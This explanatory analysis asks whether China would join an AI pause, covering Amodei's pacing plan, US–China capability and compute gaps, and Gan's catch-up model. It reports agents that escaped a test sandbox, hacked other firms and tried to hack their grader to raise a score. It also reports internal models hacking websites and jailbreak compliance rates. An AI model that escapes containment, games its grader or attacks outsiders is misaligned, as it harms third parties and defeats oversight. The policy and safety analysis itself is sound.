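# Would China Join an AI Pause? The Holdout Argument, the Evidence and the Means of Checking

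## What an AI pause would be, and why China's absence is said to defeat it

An AI pause is a proposed halt to building artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable than today's best. People would keep using existing models, and researchers would continue safety work. Supporters want more time because they fear loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The most common objection is that if the United States and its allies stop, Chinese laboratories will carry on and take the lead, so the pause would give away the democracies' advantage without reducing the danger.

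*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of developing stronger ones. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. Engineers measure the compute of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips carry out. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. This helps explain why arguments about slowing China so often become arguments about chips.

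A *pause* stops the growth of AI capability. *Pacing* slows that growth so that safety work can keep up. An *allied pause* would bind the United States and friendly states but not China, while a *joint pause* would bind both the United States and China. A *holdout* is a party whose refusal to join makes an agreement not worth keeping for the others. Many countries could stay outside a pause without being holdouts, because they lack the chips and engineers to reach the frontier. Calling China a holdout is therefore a prediction that a pause would not be worth keeping without it, and that prediction may be wrong.

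### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell backed the letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to the overview *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

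By mid-2026 some of the companies were making a version of the argument themselves. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people driving each step. The company wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), was stronger than the report, in which Anthropic wrote of the world having the *option* to slow down. Anthropic would support an actual pause only if well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) named the United States and China as the countries that mattered most, and added that everyone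 had to be able to verify the rules.

An accident then made the subject urgent. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken out of a sealed test setting and got onto the internet. To get a better score on a cybersecurity test, they had then hacked at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

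A week later, 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said the effort was needed because each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text.

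The "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios headline is a standard model from game theory in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all held back. The holdout argument applies the same reasoning to states instead of companies. It may fit states less well than it seems to, because some governments might sincerely prefer to stop if the other side stopped too. Game theorists call that situation an assurance game, where the obstacle is each side's doubt about the other. Good checks go a long way towards solving an assurance game, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each side must also face a penalty for cheating.

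### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly backed a slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, he writes that since roughly that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it had become good at building the next generation of AI, and that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he cites the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored its work. Amodei grants that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that a swarm with the same faults and more ability could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a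 network of hijacked computers. That forecast is his own extrapolation, and the case for acting quickly depends heavily on it.

He is dismissive of the 2023 letter, arguing that it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying their alignment (how far a system's behaviour matches what its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

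The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside assessors, such as the evaluation group METR, lasting access like that of an employee. The assessors check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators.
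- *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do and needs government support.
- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

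Only global coordination needs Beijing's consent, but China also limits how far the democracies can slow down together. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critical reading of the essay, reports that they can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei defends this limit by arguing that Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they escaped those risks, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. According to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026), he also warned that if the United States sharply limited itself in the belief that China would follow, and China did not, Beijing would gain a geopolitical advantage. He therefore demands strict checks.

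Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all welcomed the essay the same day. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, points to the large competitive, financial and political interests that also shape what such people say in public, without doubting their sincerity outright. President Trump, however, opposed slowing down, and China's foreign ministry objected to the essay's call for curbs on Chinese AI, as the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported.

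### How Amodei's position on a full pause has shifted

Amodei's pacing plan is not a call to pause. According to the September essay, pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

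Six days later, on 6 December, he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He rated the chances of such a pause as "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, and added "but we should try". *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the post at length.

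The two statements agree on feasibility, since something with a very low chance of happening is close to infeasible. They are harder to reconcile on whether a pause would be desirable. If China has verifiably stopped too, the fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first no longer applies. The other objections from November still do. A joint pause would delay the benefits of AI just as an allied one would, and someone who thinks the industry can build safely at a measured pace has less need of a full stop. The fear of a Chinese lead was probably Amodei's main objection in November, and without it he probably judges the extra time for safety worth the delay. This reading also fits the condition that Anthropic had set in June.

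In practice he expects a "global slowdown" from several sources at once. The democracies pace their own companies through strong regulation. Export controls on chips, tighter security at the laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a new model on a stronger model's outputs) hold China back enough to let the democracies do this. China also slows itself somewhat, because AI is a "mundane political threat" to the Communist Party, much as the country's technology industry was. Finally, the two sides negotiate some restraint, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses. A treaty would play only a minor part, and most of the slowdown needs no Chinese promise, because China would slow down under constraints from others or for its rulers' own domestic reasons.

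Press accounts differ on which measure he expects to provide at least an extra year or two for safety research. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, links that estimate to a global pause. A South Korean report by 정, *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (2026), links it to the package of controls and partial restraint. If the package alone could provide a year or two, a joint pause would have to offer much more than that to justify the trouble of negotiating it.

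### Why China, and three questions about it

The debate is mostly about the United States and China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls American and Chinese companies "far and away the global leaders" in frontier models. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five companies in the United States could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that one in China, DeepSeek, now could too. By January 2026, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was describing China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Other states with strong AI industries are mostly American allies, whom Washington can hope to bring into an allied pause. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement while at OpenAI,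 thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because a commitment by those two would sway the rest.

The claim that China's absence defeats a pause combines three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another.

Whether a pause fails without China depends on how long safety work takes and how long the American lead is. If the work takes less time than the lead provides, the United States can slow down alone and still be ahead at the end. Amodei, who talks of a year or two, suggests that a modest amount of time would do a great deal of good. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, holds that getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. Both accept that the lead limits what the United States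 can do alone, but they disagree about how much time is needed. Bauschard objects that nobody has specified what the lead consists of. A country might be ahead in model benchmarks and behind in robotics or manufacturing, and a higher place on a leaderboard does not by itself let one army defeat another.

Many advocates of a pause would agree that it needs China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which says China must sign the treaty too. The objection that China would race ahead applies to these advocates' proposals only if China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

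Whether China would join depends on the terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. According to Guancha, Amodei wants any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. If Salib is right, that condition could produce the refusal Amodei expects. China's refusal of a deal that freezes the American lead would reveal little about whether it would accept a more equal one. Lifland and Amodei also disagree about the order of steps. Lifland would have the United States pause first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. The United States would resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed determined to race. Amodei would have nobody stop until China is bound.

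Whether China would be willing to pause is a separate question from verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. A Chinese government that sincerely wanted a pause might still refuse foreign inspectors in its data centres, and American intelligence might detect a large secret training run whether or not Beijing had signed anything. Anthropic's embedded evaluators offer only limited experience, because the company invited them in and a rival state would be far warier of such access. Imperfect checks would be enough if they exposed a breach while the other side could still respond. The time available would depend on how fast a country that kept going could close the gap with one that had stopped.

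## How quickly China could catch a paused leader

A follower's *catch-up time* is the number of months it needs, working at full speed, to reach the level at which the leader has stopped. It can be much longer than the lead itself, because a follower that has been copying the leader runs out of things to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would take about a year to catch a United States that had halted. Tests of actual models can be used to check the estimate of the lead, but the one-year estimate rests on a theory of how followers make progress, because no leading country has ever stopped.

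### The gap in capability

One of the narrowest gaps between American and Chinese models is on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) uses Arena scores to compare the two countries. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). The widely quoted gap of 2.7% is those 39 points as a share of the score, which means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. In May 2023, when GPT-4 led by more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), the figure was at least 85. So Chinese models have become nearly as good at pleasing people in conversation, which is probably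 easier than finishing a long engineering task.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much wider gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave the model nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. It analysed the results with a method also used for school tests, in which a model's chance of success on a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was only about two months behind the frontier.

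The gap is small on familiar public tests but grows on unfamiliar ones. On a well-known set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so cherry-picking is unlikely to explain the pattern.

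The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, with closed ones. This differs slightly from comparing Chinese models with American ones, although the strongest open models are Chinese. The open models trailed by an average of four months, or eight index points.

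Those two numbers don't quite match. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points is about seven months of progress. The mismatch is probably because American models improved faster than the old trend in early 2026. When the leader speeds up, the lag in months shrinks even if the follower is no nearer in capability. To catch a paused leader, the follower has to close the gap in capability, so the shorter lag may make it look closer than it is.

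On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out in June, so the gap by release date was a matter of weeks. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) noted that Kimi K3 beat both American models in front-end coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, concluded that China had caught up. The newsletter Interconnects was more cautious. It had estimated the gap at six to nine months and cut that to perhaps three to five.

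A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how well the same model could hack. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, and the American models reached 28.5. Hacking is a narrow field, and the testers called their results preliminary, but the American lead was large in an area close to the abilities that worry advocates of a pause.

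All of these comparisons use models available to the public or to testers. A commenter on the forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* pointed out that Anthropic already had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, months before outsiders could compare anything with it, and put the true gap at about six months. For a pause, the right comparison is with the leader's best internal model, since the leader would stop at that level. With this correction, and with more weight on hard tasks than on conversation, a gap of four to eight months looks like a fair estimate for mid-2026. The lower half of that range has become more likely since Kimi K3.

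### The gap in compute

Estimates of the American lead over China in compute differ by a factor of two. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten used a figure of ten times. An earlier analysis by the AI Futures Project put the lead at about five times and expected it to hold, because Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025.

National totals can mislead, though, because catching up depends on how much compute a single project can use. By the same analysis, Google, which probably had the most compute of any company, had only about 15% of the world's advanced supply. OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips, it could therefore run a project much closer in compute to the American ones than the totals suggest.

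Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model, released in November 2025, with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about 16 times higher. Yet the two models scored only five points apart on Epoch's index. Either Moonshot used its chips far more efficiently than OpenAI did, or it drew on work that others had already done.

Chinese laboratories can buy processors made in China, import foreign ones where export rules allow, or rent time on foreign ones in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Since 19 November a US rule has required licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing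 power to Chinese companies. No American rule can stop China making its own chips, so their quality and number set the minimum China could do if it were cut off from foreign ones.

The early effects look substantial. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the launch to early 2027 or later.

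These are anonymous forecasts about a week-old rule, and the Moonshot forecast assumes a total loss of access. Release intervals are also a rough measure of speed, since a company that releases models half as often may improve each one more. Z.AI has found one way around its shortage. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size of the delayed model, and said that a new design lets the smaller model match models with two to three trillion parameters.

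### Own research and diffusion

A follower can make progress by doing its own research, which takes compute, skilled people and, increasingly, help from its own AI models. It can also adopt what the leader has found, which economists call *diffusion*. Methods spread between laboratories through published papers, open models that anyone can take apart, engineers who change jobs, and theft.

Distillation is the channel that gets the most attention. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. Distillation partly substitutes for chips, because the compute needed to find out what a good answer looks like has already gone into the stronger model. That may explain how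 Moonshot got so close on a sixteenth of the compute.

Other signs also suggest that diffusion matters a great deal. One source in The Business Times' report blamed Z.AI's delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI was relying on distillation. The Decoder says Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. But this is weak evidence, because a model from a company that had put little effort into hacking skills would show the same weakness.

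An American pause would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to distil and no newer algorithms to steal. This is one of the AI Futures Project's main arguments for an American slowdown. How much China would slow depends on how much of its progress relies on American models and algorithms.

### Gan's model of the follower

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked this out in a formal model in November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering of machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and diffusion. If F is the leader's capability, B the follower's and t the time in months, the equation is:

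dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − B, 0)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a* and grows with its research capacity, at the rate γ. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up only with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) represents how much AI helps AI research, and rises tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top.

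The term after the plus sign is diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap between the follower and the leader each month. The follower therefore learns quickly when it is far behind and more slowly as it catches up. Diffusion stops if the follower passes the leader.

The effect of a halt is easiest to see if own research stays constant. The gap G then shrinks each month by a + δG, and the follower catches up after

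T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that has been keeping pace six months behind and gets about 80% of its progress from diffusion would take about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its original speed, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. Halfway there, the follower is moving at about 60% of its original speed, and at the end at about 20%, with only its own research left. The first half of the gap takes a little under four months and the second half more than eight.

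In the full version of the model, the follower's own research accelerates. In Gan's fit of this version, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion.

The 12 months is an input to this calculation, however. Gan took the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, took six months as the middle of its range for the lead, and solved for the values of *a* and δ that produce both. The 81% diffusion share is the result, and Gan says nobody has measured it. The model shows that a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time are compatible, and how dependent on the leader China would have to be for both to hold. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

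The AI Futures Project also supplied the 18 months that AI would take to climb from 0 to 1 at full speed, the 75% chance of catastrophe on the way, and the 40% chance under strict regulation. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan set the size of the danger and the value of safety research to match those numbers. The growth rate of compute, the square-root rule and the assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader are Gan's own.

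### If most Chinese progress is home-grown

Gan varies the assumption that matters most, the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The rest comes from the follower's own research. Each row below describes a follower six months behind the leader when the leader stops.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research, compared with the leader's pace | Catch-up time |
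|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 (half the leader's compute) | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 (the leader's compute) | 4.4 months |

A follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion needs exactly six months to catch up, because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with the compute the leader had at the time. A follower with equal compute needs only 4.4 months for the same work. On Gan's assumptions, research capacity grows by about 41% in six months, so this follower starts with that much more capacity than the leader had at the same stage, and its capacity keeps growing as it catches up. This case would apply if China had just pooled its chips into one project.

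The weakest part of the 12-month case is its assumption that the follower can do very little research of its own. It puts that research at 0.13 of the leader's pace, which under the square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Estimates of China's compute are far higher. With a fifth of the American total, China's own research would run at about 0.45 of the leader's pace, and the table gives a catch-up time of roughly seven and a half months. With a tenth, the pace would be about 0.32 and the catch-up time roughly eight and a half months. Comparing single companies gives a similar result, since DeepSeek's 1% of world supply is also between a tenth and a fifth of OpenAI's share. Even the sixteenfold difference in compute between the training runs of Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 would give a catch-up time of only about nine months.

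The one-year estimate could still be right if Chinese laboratories get much less research out of each chip than American ones, through weaker hardware or less experience, though the efficiency of their published models suggests otherwise. It could also be right if diffusion is stronger than the compute figures imply, as Z.AI's trouble with distillation hints. On the evidence so far, seven to nine months seems a better central guess if the United States stopped in late 2026, and a year is closer to the favourable end.

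American policy could lengthen the catch-up time. Starting from the 12-month case, Gan estimates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, to represent chip controls, would add a month and a half. Halving the rate of diffusion, to represent better security, would add almost three months. If the new chip rule halved the speed of Moonshot's own research, as a doubled release interval might suggest, the simple formula would give about 16 months instead of 12. If a follower relied wholly on its own work, tighter security would add nothing, and only chip controls could slow it.

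In Gan's equation, diffusion closes a share of the gap each month, but stealing a finished model would close it in a day. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from secure against state intelligence services. It concludes that racing ahead might hand the results to China, and that pausing capability work while tightening security could leave the United States with a larger lead later.

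### When only the leader slows down

In Gan's model, a leader that slows down instead of stopping stays ahead for good if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because diffusion cannot carry a follower past the leader. At full speed the leader spends half of its compute on capability research. In the 12-month case it could cut that to about 0.86% and never lose the lead, but at 0.5% the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The leader would need to keep more compute on capability research if the follower's own research were faster. By the same formula, it would need about 9% if the follower's research ran at 0.42 of the leader's full-speed pace, and about 25% at 0.71. Slowing down also shrinks the lead long before anyone overtakes the leader, which leaves it less time to react if something goes wrong.

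Being overtaken during a pause is not always decisive either. Gan simulates a leader that stands still for 36 months while the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts with three years of accumulated compute and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 40, because the follower progresses slowly once it is in front and has no one left to learn from. The result would not hold if the follower were better at making progress on its own.

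Even if the leader stays ahead, a country that keeps racing can cause a catastrophe. Gan gives each country's AI programme a monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control, which rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. If both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80%, including 13 percentage points from the follower. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the longest it can without being overtaken, and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%.

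Some rules that make the leader safer increase the risk to the world as a whole. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which forces companies to slow down whenever their estimated risk exceeds it. Another makes companies wait some months before using their newest models for AI research. Gan finds that, for the leader alone, the ceiling cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and the delay cuts it to 68%. When the follower races, the ceiling raises the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 97% and the delay raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where each month is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and the world spends longer with two very powerful programmes running, one of which has done much less safety work.

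The AI Futures Project prefers risk limits to fixed limits on compute because risk limits slow development late, when time is most valuable. In Gan's model, however, a fixed limit does better against a racing rival. The global chance of catastrophe in the model is 41% when 5% of compute goes to capability research and 25% to safety, shares close to those the AI Futures Project suggests for its simpler option.

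The finding that the ceiling and the delay raise global risk depends on Gan's assumption that once either country reaches the top of the scale, the risk from both stops, for instance because the winner uses its AI to shut down dangerous projects elsewhere. Slowing the leader near the finish then prolongs the danger. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it reaches the top itself, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with the race alone, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the delay. The ceiling and the delay no longer raise the risk, but only because the race alone already makes a catastrophe almost certain. The fixed limit on compute still helps, lowering the chance to 86%.

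Under that alternative, the leader's 12-month pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 94% instead of 29%, because the follower still completes its own dangerous climb in capability. How much the follower cares about safety then matters more than how long the leader waits. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the pause would bring the chance down to 62%. If it kept its slower programme but took up half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would be 47%. On these numbers, an American pause that gave Chinese laboratories better safety methods would do more good than one that only gave the United States more time.

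## Does a pause without China cede ground? The strategic argument

Losing a lead matters only if it has bad consequences. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summed up the holdout argument: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report that favours talks with Beijing. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes a similar objection even to pacing.

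Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the fullest account of what would follow, in two versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months and China puts them to work faster in its factories, its army and its sales abroad. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, had made much the same case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

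Both documents argue for the largest possible lead. Neither is mainly about a pause, but their argument extends easily to one. If a lead prevents serious harm, and an allied pause gives the lead away, then the pause causes that harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in measures that hold back Chinese competitors, though it has also turned away customers by barring companies with majority Chinese ownership. Regardless of that interest, the argument has to be judged on its merits.

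### Four harms

*Military advantage.* Anthropic expects a government that controls a new model to deploy its capabilities within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it first against American infrastructure. Chhabra thinks even parity in AI would give China "transformative advantages", partly because its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's and could turn the same AI into more weapons.

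His main evidence is a spying campaign from September 2025, in which hackers working for the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations and left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to AI. The campaign shows how useful AI is to an attacker. But the AI was Anthropic's own Claude Code, so the hackers did not need China to lead in AI, and the American lead did not prevent the attacks.

Some analysts doubt that Chinese parity in AI would be dangerous. In *The AI Trilemma*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilising, since the only country ever to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. That analogy is weak for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against nuclear powers. The Cairo Review says that the Chinese companies at the frontier are civilian and have little or no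 link to the army. Even if that is true, the army can still buy their models, and Anthropic reports that the army has used DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

*Repression.* The need for people to watch and punish others has always limited authoritarian governments, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove that limit. It cites Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This is probably the best-documented of the four harms, but the one a pause would affect least. China can use the models it already has against its own citizens, whether or not American companies are training better ones.

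An American lead could also endanger American democracy. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence strong enough to dominate other states would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain.

*Rules set by an authoritarian state.* Anthropic thinks the countries that supply the world's AI will shape its norms. In the second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence over those markets. But the two companies win there with cheaper and slightly less capable models. American companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, so it would damage their position abroad only if customers cared a lot about having the newest ones.

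One argument against pausing without China is that less careful developers would take the lead. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. However, the CAISI test measured how readily a model assists misuse, which is poor evidence of whether its developer would lose control of a far stronger model.

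The first three harms are reasons not to fall behind. The fourth endangers everyone when China races, so it is a reason to want China to stop as well as a reason not to stop alone.

### Loss of control reaches everyone

The usual reply to the ceding-ground argument is that losing control of AI would hurt every country, including the one that caused it. Katzke and Futerman point out that the case for racing assumes AI will be able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. If an AI that powerful got out of control, it would threaten the state that built it as much as its rivals. The Center for American Progress similarly argues that a rogue system that spread chaos across China would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that the party probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from an American company in a hurry than from a Chinese one. On this view, neither government needs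 to trust the other, because each has a selfish reason to prevent a loss of control.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and still oppose an American pause without China. If a Chinese laboratory would lose control of its AI whether or not American developers paused, an American pause removes only the American part of the risk. And if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, the world may be safer if they build advanced AI first.

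The evidence that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones is mixed. American companies publish more about safety, but in July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, and both largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards. American companies may have more such incidents because their models are stronger, or they may just report more of them. The record is much better evidence that they are more open than that they are less likely to lose control of their models.

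### Spending the lead on safety

A country with a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes for, can pause without falling behind, as long as the pause is shorter than the time its rival needs to catch up. Amodei makes a similar point in his September essay, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work without sacrificing the American lead.

There are two good rejoinders. The first, from Lifland, is that the allowance is far too small, even if AI speeds up safety research. He concludes that the United States needs a deal with China, but someone less worried about the risk could conclude that the pause is pointless.

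Anthropic wants to use the lead to deter aggression, attract allies and bargain with Beijing, but a country that has used up 18 months of lead on safety no longer has it for those purposes. It would also resume development with China close behind. Anthropic warns that a close race makes companies release models with fewer precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

I would give the first rejoinder more weight than the second. A lead over China adds little to safety if it is never used to slow down, and the leading companies won't slow down unless something makes them, because they are also racing one another. So anyone who defends a lead partly on safety grounds has to accept giving up some of it, though people can reasonably disagree about how much.

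### A coalition that leaves China out

Amodei's long-standing plan is for democracies to move first. In a 2024 essay, which The Cairo Review quotes, he wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that joined, until even the adversaries would be better off accepting the coalition's terms.

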